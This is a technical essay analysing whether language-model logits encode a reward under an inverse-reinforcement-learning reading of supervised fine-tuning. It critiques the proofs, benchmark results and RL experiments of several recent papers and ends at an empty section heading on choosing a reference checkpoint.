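In June 2025, Li, Xu and colleagues published their version of the argument in *Generalist Reward Models*. Their Proposition 1 states that the logits of a model trained by next-token prediction solve an IRL objective defined on stored demonstrations. The proof takes one line because they start from the formula after the cancellation, $\sum_t[Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)]$, where each bracketed term is already the logarithm of a softmax. They apply the result to both pre-training and SFT because the two use the same loss.

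Li, Vu and colleagues, who supplied the Eliza example, published their version of the result in October 2025, also as Proposition 1. They start from the maximum-entropy problem with its penalty and carry out the cancellation themselves, so they list conditions that are implicit in the June paper: no discount and a "linear conjugate", which amounts to no penalty on the reward. They state the result for SFT only.

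The two groups extract different rewards from the same logits. Li, Xu and colleagues apply the inverse soft Bellman operator, which gives the endogenous reward:

$$\hat r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-V(s').$$

Li, Vu and colleagues drop the two values, keep $\log\pi(a\mid s)$, and then subtract the log-probability under an earlier checkpoint. Even before that subtraction, the two rewards can differ in sign, because the endogenous reward can be positive and a log-probability is never above zero.

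### The conditions

The discount changes only how much weight each token gets. The same cancellation gives $\sum_t\gamma^{t-1}\log\pi_Q(a_t\mid s_t)$, which is SFT with less weight on later tokens when $\gamma<1$. At $\gamma=0.99$, the 300th token would get about 5% of the weight of the first. Setting $\gamma=1$ weights all tokens equally, as in ordinary SFT.

Dropping the penalty causes a larger problem. Garg and colleagues guarantee a unique reward only when $\psi$ is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount $\mu$. Li, Vu and colleagues rely on the same property to claim that learning the reward is at least as stable as learning the policy. Their Theorem 2 bounds the error in the reward by the error in the policy divided by $\mu$. But SFT has no penalty, so $\mu$ is zero and the bound is infinite. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the reward they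 go on to use.

The proof has another problem. It assumes that the policy matches the expert exactly at the solution, and deduces that the slope of $\psi$ is zero there. If the penalty $\psi$ is strongly convex, its slope is zero at only one reward, which doesn't depend on the demonstrations. With a squared penalty, that reward is zero for every token.

The two losses are equal no matter who wrote the demonstrations. The writers' skill matters only if we want to call the learned reward the expert's reward. Li, Xu and colleagues assume that the expert is soft-optimal for some true reward. No text could contradict this assumption, because any set of positive probabilities is soft-optimal for some reward. If most writers in the training data make the same mistake, IRL finds a reward that favours the mistake. Li, Xu and colleagues note that responses that occur often in the training data get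 a higher reward.

### What the equivalence leaves undetermined

A reward and its Q-function determine each other, but many Q-functions give the same language model. Adding a number $c(s)$ to every logit at state $s$ changes neither the probabilities nor the SFT loss, but $Q(s,a)$ and $V(s)$ both rise by $c(s)$, and the recovered reward becomes

$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+c(s)-c(s').$$

This is potential-based shaping with $\Phi=-c$, so the freedom to shift the logits here is the same freedom that Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999.

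One can always compute a definite $V$ from a trained network's logits, but SFT doesn't make that value correct, because its loss has no gradient in the direction of a uniform shift of the logits. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that the state value in a language model's logits can be "arbitrarily inaccurate" for this reason.

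Cao and colleagues proved that these shifts account for all of the ambiguity. For any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and any function $v$ of the state, exactly one reward makes that policy soft-optimal with $v$ as its soft value. Without a discount, for text, it is

$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-v(s').$$

A counting argument explains the result. With $k$ possible tokens, each state has $k$ rewards but only $k-1$ free probabilities, since the probabilities must sum to 1, so they leave one number per state undetermined. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out which changes of reward preserve the optimal policy in several settings, including maximum-entropy learning. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the counting result beyond finite problems. It adds that behaviour gives no information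 about the rewards of actions that the optimal policy never takes.

Even with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one missing number per state is enough to let every token except the last have any reward. Each of these tokens leads to a new state $s'$, so its reward contains its own free number, $v(s')$. For example, setting $v(s')=v(s)+\log\pi(a\mid s)$ makes all of their rewards zero and moves the whole reward to the last token. Every language model is therefore soft-optimal for a reward given only at the end of the response, so the equivalence with IRL doesn't show that SFT has learned a dense reward.

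Using $\log\pi$ as the reward corresponds to setting $v=0$ everywhere. Cao and colleagues point out that a constant value function corresponds to a myopic demonstrator, who picks each action only for its immediate reward. That is an odd assumption for a calculation, where an early step matters mostly because later steps use its result.

More data of the same kind can't remove the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues show that one can recover the reward up to a constant from behaviour under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments. Ordinary demonstrations provide neither, and adding a token to a text always has the same effect in them.

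### A two-token example

Suppose a model answers "What is 5 × 12?" with the token "6" and then "0". It gives "6" a probability of 0.8 and then "0" a probability of 0.9, so the log-probabilities are −0.22 and −0.11. If we set the value of the prompt and the value after the end to zero, the value after "6" can still be any number, and each row below fits the same model.

| Value after "6" | Reward of "6" | Reward of "0" | Total |
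|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.11 | −0.33 |
| −0.22 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| 2 | −2.22 | 1.89 | −0.33 |
| −2 | 1.78 | −2.11 | −0.33 |

Either digit can get the higher reward, and the reward of "6" can be positive, negative or zero. Comparing the rewards of alternative tokens at the same position is no more reliable. Suppose the model gives the wrong first digit "5" a probability of 0.2 (log-probability −1.61). If the value after "5" is −3 and the value after "6" is 0, the wrong digit gets a reward of 1.39 and the right one gets −0.22. The tokens after "5" then get 3 points less reward in total, so "5" remains the less likely choice.

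The model determines the total reward of a response, up to a constant that is the same for all responses to the prompt. It also determines the soft advantage, $Q(s,a)-V(s)$, which is the token's log-probability. A token's advantage includes both its own reward and the rewards that can follow, and the model does not determine how much comes from the token's own reward. Li, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that even full knowledge of the expert's policy wouldn't reveal the true reward, so they compare total rewards for whole responses when analyzing accuracy.

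The log-ratio of two models is also unchanged, since adding the same constant to every logit at a position doesn't affect the log-probabilities. It is therefore well defined and can be read as a difference between two advantages. Reading it as the reward for the token itself also requires choosing $v$, which the probabilities don't determine.

A log-probability is a poor measure of quality, even when read as an advantage. If a writer picks at random among 100 equally good words, each has a log-probability of −4.6, while a word that grammar forces has one of about zero. The 100 words score lower because the advantage is measured against the soft value, which includes a bonus for randomness. Subtracting a reference model's log-probability removes this effect if the reference model spreads its choices in the same way.

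The choice of $v$ can also affect training. In theory, rewards that differ only by shaping give the same expected gradient, because the sum of rewards from a token onwards changes only by $v(s)$, which acts as a baseline. Li, Vu and colleagues trained four models with $\log\pi$ alone as the reward and, in another run, with the two values added back. As printed, the formula for the second run contains no reference model, so the two rewards differ only by shaping. Yet the version with the values won 8 to 14 percentage points more of its comparisons against the SFT model, across three sets of prompts. Their full method, which drops the values but subtracts a checkpoint's log-probability, did better than both. They conclude that the values are noisy, but if the printed formula is right, keeping the values helped without that subtraction.

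### When inverse reinforcement learning changes the training

The equivalence itself changes nothing about how one trains a model. Wulfmeier and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, kept the penalty that the 2025 papers drop, so their version of IRL does produce a different model. Their loss, averaged over the tokens of the demonstrations, is

$$-\log\pi(a\mid s)+\lambda\big(\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma v(s')\big)^2.$$

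The expression in brackets is the recovered reward. The paper calls the squared term a temporal-difference regulariser because it ties each log-probability to the difference between the values at successive positions. With $\lambda=0$ the loss is the ordinary SFT loss, and a larger $\lambda$ pushes the recovered rewards towards zero.

The penalty also removes much of the ambiguity by selecting small rewards from all those that fit the same policy, but this selection has little to do with credit. Suppose there is no discount, $v$ can take any value at any prefix, and the demonstrations for a prompt share only the prompt. For a given policy and a given value of the prompt, the total reward of a response is fixed. The sum of squares is smallest when that total is split equally, so the penalty gives every token in the response the same reward. In a real network the prefixes share parameters,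 so the rewards can differ, but nothing in the penalty makes them larger for the steps that mattered.

Wulfmeier and colleagues fine-tuned T5 and PaLM 2 models on summarisation, translation and grade-school mathematics. The models were small by current standards, with at most about 3 billion parameters. Accuracy improved slightly over SFT, and answers became noticeably more varied. On English-to-German translation, the test BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100, rose from 32.3 to 34.6 at the penalty weight that did best on separate development data. The extra computation was modest, with an update of the largest T5 model taking 1,355 milliseconds instead of 1,031. On the smallest sets of summaries, SFT got worse with further training, while the penalised version did not.

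They also tested whether the recovered rewards tracked output quality, using a version of the method that mixes some of the model's own responses into the training data. They summed the rewards over each response and calculated the rank correlation between these sums and a measure of task performance, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

| Task and measure | With the penalty | Ordinary SFT |
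|---|---|---|
| Summaries, word overlap with a human summary | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| Translation, BLEU | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| Mathematics, correct final answer | 0.17 | 0.04 |

In the first two rows, the measure of quality is resemblance to a human text, so a reward that only distinguishes demonstrations from the model's own writing could correlate well with it. Mathematics is the only task here with a measure of correctness, and the correlation there was weak. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that this is because accuracy depends only on the final number, not on the rest of the solution. The correlations are for whole responses, so they don't show whether the right tokens received the reward.

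The same approach has recovered rewards much better in robotics. For a simulated hopping robot, the rewards that Garg and colleagues recovered had a correlation of 0.99 with the true rewards. They could check this because the simulator supplies the true rewards, but a text comes with no record of its writers' rewards.

The two 2025 papers instead read a reward from models trained without a penalty. Li, Xu and colleagues present this as an advantage over Wulfmeier and colleagues' method, since it needs no further training and works on any pre-trained model. But apart from a possible discount, their reward is the one in the last column of the table, which had almost no relation to quality. That result may understate how well their method works, because the correlations pool responses to many prompts. Without a discount, the summed reward of a response is $\log\pi(y\mid x)+V(x)$, where SFT leaves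 $V(x)$ arbitrary. Differences in $V(x)$ between prompts could therefore hide a real relation between reward and quality. They would cancel if one compared only responses to the same prompt.

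## Reading a reward from the logits of one model

Li, Xu and colleagues claim that a general-purpose reward model is "already latently present within any LLM trained via standard next-token prediction". With $\beta$ restored as the size of the randomness bonus and $\hat\pi$ for the trained model, their endogenous reward for a token is

$$\hat r(s,a)=\beta\log\hat\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-V(s').$$

Over a whole response, the values cancel in pairs and leave

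$$\hat r(y)=\beta\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)+V(x).$$

$V(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so the endogenous reward ranks those responses by their log-likelihood. In their limitations section, Li, Xu and colleagues warn that the model might reward itself for outputs that fit its learned patterns but are "factually incorrect or socially harmful". How useful the reward is therefore depends on how often the more likely response is also the better one.

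Even a model that copies an expert perfectly can give a wrong response a higher reward than any correct one. Suppose the expert answers a question correctly 90% of the time and spreads the correct responses evenly over 100 wordings, so that each has a probability of 0.9%. The other 10% of the time, the expert gives one wrong answer, always in the same words. At $\beta=1$, the model's reward for the wrong response is higher than its reward for each correct one by $\ln(0.1/0.009)=2.4$.

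### The two error bounds

Li, Xu and colleagues prove two theorems supporting the reward. Both assume that the expert who wrote the training text is soft-optimal for a true reward $r^*$. Pan and colleagues also list near-optimal demonstrations among the method's assumptions. For whole responses, soft-optimality makes the true reward equal to $\beta\log\pi_E(y\mid x)$ plus a constant for the prompt, where $\pi_E$ is the expert. Because this reward depends on the expert's log-likelihood, it is also higher for the wrong answer in the example above.

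The theorems measure the model's error by its worst token:

$$\varepsilon=\max_{s,a}\big|\log\pi_E(a\mid s)-\log\hat\pi(a\mid s)\big|.$$

Theorem 1 is about preferences between two responses to the same prompt. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which a judge with reward $r$ prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))$. For responses of at most $T$ tokens, the preference probabilities under $r^*$ and $\hat r$ differ by at most $\beta T\varepsilon/2$. This holds because the constants for the prompt cancel, each of the two log-likelihoods is off by at most $T\varepsilon$, and the sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4.

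Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the bound is informative only if $\beta T\varepsilon$ is below 2. At $\beta=1$ and 300 tokens, the model's probability for every token in the vocabulary, after every possible prefix, must be within about 0.7% of the expert's. If the expert gives some junk token a probability of one in a billion and the model gives it one in ten million, $\varepsilon$ is at least 4.6 and the bound is at least 690. A perfect copy of the expert has $\varepsilon=0$, but in the example its reward still favors the wrong response over a given correct one with probability 0.92. The error in the theorem is zero here because the true reward gives the same probability.

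In Theorem 2, Li, Xu and colleagues bound how far the model falls short of the expert in total true reward, before and after reinforcement learning (RL) on its own endogenous reward. The shortfall is at most of order $T^2\varepsilon$ before RL and at most of order $T\varepsilon$ after it. They attribute the difference to compounding errors. A model that imitates token by token can drift into text unlike its training data, where it makes more mistakes, whereas RL optimises whole responses.

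A smaller upper bound on the shortfall does not show that the shortfall itself is smaller, because the original model may do far better than its worst case and the theorem gives no lower bound to rule this out. The proof also assumes token rewards between 0 and 1, so the shortfall can never exceed $T$. With $\varepsilon=4.6$ and $\beta=1$, both bounds are greater than $T$, so neither limits the shortfall any further.

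The comparison also depends on what one counts. The theorem assumes that the expert maximises reward plus an entropy bonus, but it then scores all three policies on reward alone. With the bonus included, the score of any policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r^*(y)]+\beta H(\pi)=V^*(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_E).$$

The original model then falls short of the expert by $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the expert, which is at most $\beta T\varepsilon$, so its bound is also linear in $T$ before any RL. The model after RL does worse on this measure. Without an entropy bonus, RL puts all the probability on the most likely response $y$, and the model then falls short of the expert by $\beta\log(1/\pi_E(y\mid x))$ even if the original model was a perfect copy. In the example, the shortfall is zero for the perfect copy and 2.3 for the model after RL. On the theorem's measure, the model after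 RL scores 2.2 points higher than the expert, although it always gives the wrong answer.

### What reinforcement learning does with this reward

Suppose that training includes an entropy bonus of weight $\eta$. The best policy is then a power of the original one:

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\hat\pi(y\mid x)^{\beta/\eta}.$$

When $\eta$ equals $\beta$, the exponent is 1 and RL returns the model it started from. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) proves the same result for a wider class of decision problems, with the policy's own log-probability as the reward. As $\eta$ shrinks, the exponent grows and probability moves towards the most likely response.

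In practice, RL on language models usually penalizes departure from the starting model instead of adding an entropy bonus. With a KL penalty of weight $\kappa$, the exponent is $1+\beta/\kappa$. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) gives this result for $\beta=1$. Even a heavy penalty leaves the exponent above 1, so the optimum is always somewhat more concentrated than the starting model.

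In the example, an exponent of 2 cuts the chance of a correct answer from 90% to 45%, and an exponent of 4 cuts it to 0.7%. If the model instead gives one fixed correct response 10% of the time and spreads its errors over 100 wordings, an exponent of 2 raises the success rate from 10% to 55%. Training on likelihood helps when correct solutions resemble one another more than errors do. This may often be true in mathematics, because there are more ways to make a mistake than there are standard methods, but a common misconception can also produce the same wrong solution repeatedly.

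Li, Xu and colleagues argue that a second round would add nothing. By their reasoning, the model after RL is optimal for the reward that produced it, so it already maximises the reward extracted from its logits. But the original model is also soft-optimal for its own endogenous reward, because inverse reinforcement learning defines the reward that way. With a matching entropy bonus, the same argument therefore implies that the first round would add nothing either. Without any bonus, the first round does change the model, and a second changes nothing because all the probability is already on one response. With a KL penalty, further rounds do change the model if each uses the latest model as both its starting point and its source of reward. At $\kappa=\beta$ the exponents after successive rounds are 2, 4 and 8.

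### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues studied the log-likelihood as a model's reward for itself six months before the endogenous reward appeared. They call the process sharpening, and they do not present the likelihood as a recovered human reward. They observe that a model can't create information by training on its own outputs, so any gain must come from making existing knowledge easier to use. Computing the likelihood of a finished response is easy, but finding the most likely response is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning that no known method does it efficiently for every model. Sharpening uses computation during training to search for likely responses, so that the model needn't repeat the search for each answer.

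Their theory shows that the number of samples a sharpening method needs grows with $1/\hat\pi(y^*\mid x)$, where $y^*$ is the most likely response, because the method must sample that response before it can favour it. Near ties are a further difficulty for RL, because two responses with almost the same likelihood earn almost the same reward, and training must be very precise to separate them.

Huang and colleagues first tested the idea without any training. They drew 50 responses to each problem, kept the one with the highest likelihood, and compared its accuracy with that of greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step. The tasks included grade-school and competition mathematics, logic puzzles and university science questions. Keeping the likeliest response beat a single random sample for every model on every task. It did not always beat greedy decoding, but every model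 improved on at least one task, and every task had at least one model that improved. Most of the gain came within the first 10 or 20 samples.

Accuracy sometimes fell as the number of samples grew. Huang and colleagues give two reasons. Some models were too weak for their likelihoods to be a good guide to correctness. The method also favours short responses, so an answer with little or no working can score higher than a careful solution, as happened with GPT-3.5 on grade-school mathematics.

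They also found that correct responses had higher log-likelihoods than incorrect ones on every task. But that comparison pools responses to different problems. Easy problems probably have shorter solutions and get more correct responses, which would produce the same pattern even if log-likelihood didn't help in choosing between two answers to one problem. The 50-sample test is better evidence because it compares responses to the same problem.

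Two other scores generally did better in the same test. One is the log-likelihood divided by the length of the response, which removes the advantage of short answers. The other is majority voting, which picks the most common final answer among the samples. Voting adds up the probability of all the wordings of an answer, so in the example it would choose the correct one by 90 to 10.

Fine-tuning on the most likely of 50 samples preserved some of the gain. Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, improved on the greedy baseline by 19% on competition mathematics, 12% on logic puzzles and 2% on grade-school mathematics, in relative terms. Mistral-7B improved by 9% on competition mathematics, with an uncertainty of 6%. These figures somewhat overstate the typical gain, because Huang and colleagues chose pairs of model and task where sampling had already worked well and reported the best checkpoint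 of each run.

### Ranking responses on RM-Bench

Li, Xu and colleagues tested the endogenous reward on RM-Bench, a set of 1,327 prompts with correct and incorrect responses. Liu, Yao and colleagues (*RM-Bench*, 2024) built the set because earlier tests often paired a strong model's answer with a weak model's, so a scorer could succeed by recognising the stronger model's style. GPT-4o wrote both responses in most RM-Bench pairs. For chat, Liu and colleagues got it to insert a factual error into its own correct answer. For mathematics and code, they sampled several solutions and took one that passed an automatic check and one that failed. The safety pairs contrast a refusal with a harmful answer, or a helpful answer with a needless refusal.

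Each response comes in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the three "easy" comparisons the correct response has the more elaborate style, in the three "normal" ones the styles match, and in the three "hard" ones the incorrect response is more elaborate. A scorer based only on substance would be equally accurate on all three groups, while one that always gave the more elaborate response a higher score would get 100% on the easy comparisons, about 50% on the normal ones and 0% on the hard ones.

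The endogenous reward came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table compares the reward's accuracy with that of Skywork-Reward, an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on preference data, and a "generative verifier", which prompts the same Qwen model to judge whether a response is good.

| Accuracy (%) | Endogenous reward | Skywork-Reward | Generative verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 84.7 | 69.5 | 60.1 |
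| Safety | 91.2 | 95.7 | 86.4 |
| Mathematics | 56.7 | 60.6 | 58.5 |
| Code | 53.2 | 54.5 | 36.8 |
| Easy | 86.9 | 89.0 | 70.7 |
| Normal | 74.4 | 74.7 | 65.3 |
| Hard | 49.4 | 46.6 | 57.8 |
| Average | 70.2 | 70.1 | 64.6 |

Li, Xu and colleagues emphasise that the endogenous reward has the highest average, ahead of rewards trained on expensive preference data. It leads Skywork-Reward by 0.1 points, but the two averages appear to use different weights. Skywork's 70.1 is the plain mean of its four subject scores, while the endogenous reward's reported 70.2 is close to its mean weighted by the number of prompts, which is 70.3. The endogenous reward leads by 71.5 to 70.1 if both scores are plain means, but Skywork leads by 72.1 to 70.3 if both are weighted by the number of prompts.

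The breakdown by subject is more relevant to reasoning. The reward did best on chat, where the errors were false statements inserted into otherwise good answers. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the word "entanglement" replaces "superposition" in a sentence about Schrödinger's cat. A model trained on many accounts of the experiment will assign the wrong word a low probability, so likelihood is well suited to detecting this kind of error. In mathematics and code, both responses were ordinary attempts by the same model, and the endogenous reward was only 7 points above chance in mathematics and 3 in code. Trained reward models also did poorly on these subjects, so the problem is not specific to this method.

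The test also provides little evidence about next-token prediction alone. Qwen's developers had trained the Instruct model further with preference data and reinforcement learning, so its logits already reflected judgments about good answers. The high safety score, for example, could come largely from training to refuse harmful requests.

### How the experiments add up the tokens

The easy and hard scores are puzzling if the reward is a log-likelihood. The concise chat responses average 40 tokens and the detailed ones 350 to 490, so a plain sum of log-probabilities would nearly always favour the concise response. A reward computed this way would do well on the hard comparisons and badly on the easy ones, but the results show the opposite.

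The explanation is probably in an appendix, where Li, Xu and colleagues describe the sum they actually used. They give later tokens less weight, reasoning that earlier tokens influence later ones. On RM-Bench, the weight of token $t$ is $0.93^{t-1}$, with a minimum of 0.03. The weight reaches this minimum at the 50th token, so the first 49 tokens of a 400-token response carry 57% of the total weight. This removes most of the penalty for a long response, since each token from the 50th on counts for only 3% of its log-probability.

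With unequal weights, the values no longer cancel. For a constant discount $\gamma$ and no minimum, the total is

$$\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\log\hat\pi(a_t\mid s_t)+V(x)-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=2}^{T}\gamma^{t-2}V(s_t).$$

The last term is close to a weighted average of the soft values along the response. Next-token training leaves these values arbitrary (see the section on inverse reinforcement learning). If the logits after each prefix of one response were all 5 higher, that response's reward would fall by about 5 without any change in the model's probabilities. The ranking on RM-Bench therefore depends partly on quantities that training doesn't determine, and Theorem 1 doesn't apply to this ranking because the proof works only if the values cancel.

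The discount also differs between experiments. It was 0.95 with no minimum for the reinforcement learning and for a test of varied user preferences. The appendix gives no reason for the change, so the RM-Bench settings may have been chosen partly to suit the benchmark.

Liu and colleagues tested likelihood without these weights. They took four models that others had trained with DPO on different preference datasets, and ranked the RM-Bench responses by each one's likelihood alone. Accuracy was between 44.6% and 54.4%, around chance. Subtracting the log-likelihood under the reference model raised it to between 57.5% and 62.1%, a gain of 6 to 14 points for each model. These models were different from Qwen's, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, but it shows how much a reference model can add.

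Li, Xu and colleagues also tested whether instructions could change the reward. They put a system prompt for academic, business, literary or entertainment writing before the question, then scored responses preferred in each field. With the academic prompt, accuracy was 77% on academic pairs and 53% on entertainment pairs. With the entertainment prompt, it was 72% on entertainment pairs and 30% on academic ones. The reward favored the requested kind of writing, as expected of a likelihood that depends on the prompt. This is useful for matching a user's taste, but when changing the prompt changes which response scores higher, the difference reflects suitability rather than truth.

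### Reinforcement learning on mathematics

Li, Xu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition mathematics, using rewards from a frozen copy of the same model. Accuracy rose on all five test sets.

| Test set | Before RL (%) | After RL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 19.0 | 20.4 |
| AMC | 42.3 | 49.4 |
| MATH-500 | 63.0 | 67.4 |
| Minerva | 12.1 | 22.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.4 | 34.2 |
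| Average | 33.0 | 38.8 |

They describe these as initial results. The 4.4-point gain on MATH-500 is 22 of 500 problems, with one attempt at each, and the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of about 3 points. The Minerva gain is less likely to be noise, and it accounts for more than a third of the rise in the average.

Some of the improvement may come from a change in how the model writes its answers. In the one example that Li, Xu and colleagues print, the problem is to find the smallest positive $a$ for which all roots of $x^3+ax^2+ax+1$ are real. The original model correctly derives a condition on $a$, then writes a Python program to solve it. It cannot run the program, so it makes up an output, rejects it as nonsensical, and writes another program. It continues this way until the response ends without an answer. After RL, the model factors the polynomial by hand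 and correctly answers 3.

In this example, the original model had got most of the way to a solution, so learning to work by hand and stop at an answer would have been enough for it to succeed. Li, Xu and colleagues don't report how many of the original failures were unfinished, and they have no comparison run that rewards only a finished answer in the right format. It is therefore unknown how much of the 5.8-point gain comes from better mathematics.

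The reward barely depends on how a response ends, so if the model did learn to finish, the reward didn't teach it to do so directly. With a discount of 0.95 and no minimum, the first 50 tokens carry 92% of the weight, and token 300 has a weight of about two in ten million. From that point on, a correct final answer and an endless series of programs add almost the same amount to the reward. The two printed responses also share roughly their first 40 tokens, which restate the problem. RL could still have changed the endings indirectly, if openings that score well tend to lead into ordinary written solutions.

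The experiment also doesn't test whether the reward can assign credit to individual tokens. The appendix calls the weighted sum an "outcome reward", so training appears to have used one number for each response, as it would with a score for the final answer. The gain shows at most that this number was a useful signal for whole responses.

### LC-ERD and the problem of imitation

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LC-ERD*, accept the argument that logits contain a reward but object to what it rewards. They use the term "mimetic bias" for its tendency to favour likely text whether or not the logic holds. Their remedy is to compare the model with a consensus of its own successful solutions. They sample 64 solutions to a problem, keep those that pass a check of the final answer, and average the model's logits over them, with more weight on the likelier solutions. Let $D(s)$ be the KL divergence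 of the model in training from this consensus at prefix $s$. The token reward is then

$$R(s,a)=\beta\log\hat\pi(a\mid s)+c\,\big[D(s)-\gamma D(s')\big],$$

where $c$ sets the strength of the correction. A token earns extra reward if it leads to a point where the model agrees more closely with the consensus.

The bracket has the form of potential-based shaping. If $D$ were a fixed function of the state, the correction would not change the best policy, as an appendix to the paper acknowledges, so the likelihood reward would still determine that policy. In LC-ERD the potential changes as the model trains, and a separate loss pulls the model's logits directly towards the consensus. Any lasting cure for mimetic bias has to come from the changing potential, the separate loss or the filtered solutions, because the shaping formula alone can't provide one.

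The filter also brings in outside information, because Chen and colleagues define a successful solution by a verifier or a known answer. They nonetheless describe their method as working "even in the absence of external supervision". Their proof that the resulting reward is unbiased assumes that a solution passes this check exactly when its logic is valid. This assumption fails in one of their own examples, where a sign error and a factoring error cancel out and the solution reaches the correct answer. Normalising the probabilities also leaves the recovered reward ambiguous, although they claim it makes the reward unique.

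Their experiments include an outside test of the endogenous reward on the much larger Qwen2.5-72B. Accuracy on hard competition mathematics rose from 46.2% to 53.9%, slightly above the 52.1% from STaR, which trains a model on those of its own solutions that reach the correct final answer. A process reward model reached 58.4% and LC-ERD 65.2%. The table has no error bars, but the endogenous reward's gain is similar in size to the one Li, Xu and colleagues found.

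Chen and colleagues also report a "logic consistency score", which measures how closely the steps of a solution match the consensus. The endogenous reward scored 62.4 and LC-ERD scored 91.2. However, LC-ERD trains the model to match that consensus, so its training would produce a high score whether or not the steps were sound.

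## Rewards from demonstrations alone: the fine-tuned model against an earlier checkpoint

Dense-Path REINFORCE, which Li, Vu and colleagues built on the equivalence between SFT and inverse reinforcement learning, rewards a token for becoming more likely during fine-tuning. A reward based on a single model's likelihood would instead favor common text, regardless of why it is common. The method uses only demonstrations as data, and both models in the ratio come from one SFT run.

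### The algorithm

1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on the demonstrations. Save a copy halfway through as the reference, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and keep the final model as $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$.
2. Make another copy of the final model. This copy is the policy $\pi$ that training will change, while the two scoring models stay fixed.
3. Sample a batch of prompts and have the policy write a response to each.
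4. Reward every token with its log-ratio between the two scoring models, $\hat r_t=\log\dfrac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$.
5. Add up the rewards from each token to the end of the response, without discounting: $G_t=\sum_{k\ge t}\hat r_k$.
6. Adjust the policy to raise $\sum_t G_t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$, averaged over the batch, and go back to step 3.

A token's weight in the update is its return $G_t$, which can have a different sign from the token's reward. If three tokens have rewards 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1, their returns are −0.2, −0.4 and 0.1. The first token became more likely during fine-tuning, but this update makes it less likely because the rewards after it sum to −0.4.

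The demonstrations were 100,000 prompts and responses from Open-Orca, a public collection in which language models wrote many of the responses. Li, Vu and colleagues used the same prompts for SFT and for reinforcement learning, so new prompts can't explain any gain. They started from four pretrained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and used the same settings for all four, with one response of at most 1,024 tokens per prompt.

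### Why the reward needs a reference

With $\log\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ alone as the reward, no token can raise the total score, because no log-probability is above zero. Longer solutions therefore tend to score lower. If tokens average −0.4 each, a 200-token solution scores −80 and a 20-token answer scores −8. Stopping in the middle of a solution can also score higher than finishing it. If the model gives the end-of-sequence token a probability of only 0.001 at some point in a calculation, stopping there adds −6.9 to the score, while another 100 tokens of working add −40. Li, Vu and colleagues prove the narrower result that stopping always scores at least as well as continuing when the end token is the most likely next token.

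Subtracting the reference's log-probability removes most of the penalty for length. If the reference gives the solution's tokens an average log-probability of −0.42, the 200-token solution scores +4 and the 20-token answer +0.4. Stopping in the middle no longer gives an advantage either, because both models assign about the same low probability to an end there, so its log-ratio is near zero.

On average, the reference reverses the length bias, although Li, Vu and colleagues write that it cancels the bias. Training starts with the policy equal to the SFT model. For text from that model, the average of $\log\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ at each position is minus the entropy, which is zero or negative. The average log-ratio is the KL divergence of $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is zero or positive, so each further token adds to the expected reward at the start of training. This bias towards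 long answers is weak if the two checkpoints are close, and it tends to grow as the reference moves further from the SFT model.

### Results on instruction following

Li, Vu and colleagues tested the models on general instructions and questions. On three of the four test sets, GPT-4o compared each trained model's answer with the SFT model's. Ties count as half a win, so 50% means no change. The table shows the win rates on Arena-Hard, which they describe as the best set for separating models. "Reward at the end" uses the same log-ratios but gives their sum as a single reward after the last token.

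| Win rate against SFT (%) | Token rewards | Reward at the end | Token rewards, no reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 62.5 | 60.3 | 46.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 55.2 | 54.6 | 44.9 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 40.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 58.9 | 58.0 | 48.1 |

Dense-Path REINFORCE beat the SFT model in every case, and removing the reference made every model worse than SFT. On the fourth set, MT-Bench, which scores answers from 1 to 10, the method gained between 0.2 and 0.5 points over SFT. It also beat SPIN and GSIL, two earlier methods for learning more from demonstrations, in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and test. SPIN trains a model to prefer the demonstrations to its own answers, and GSIL also learns from both the demonstrations and the model's answers.

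The tables have no error bars. A win rate near 55% over 500 comparisons would have a standard error of about 2 points, so the Qwen result, though modest, is probably not due to chance.

The reasons for the judge's preferences are less certain. Automatic judges tend to prefer longer answers, and AlpacaEval, another of the four tests, has a length-controlled win rate to correct for this. Li, Vu and colleagues report the plain win rate and give no response lengths, although their reward favours longer responses at the start of training. GPT-4 also wrote some of the Open-Orca responses, so a judge from the same model family may prefer answers that more closely resemble them. None of the four tests measures whether the steps of a solution are correct.

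### Choosing the reference checkpoint

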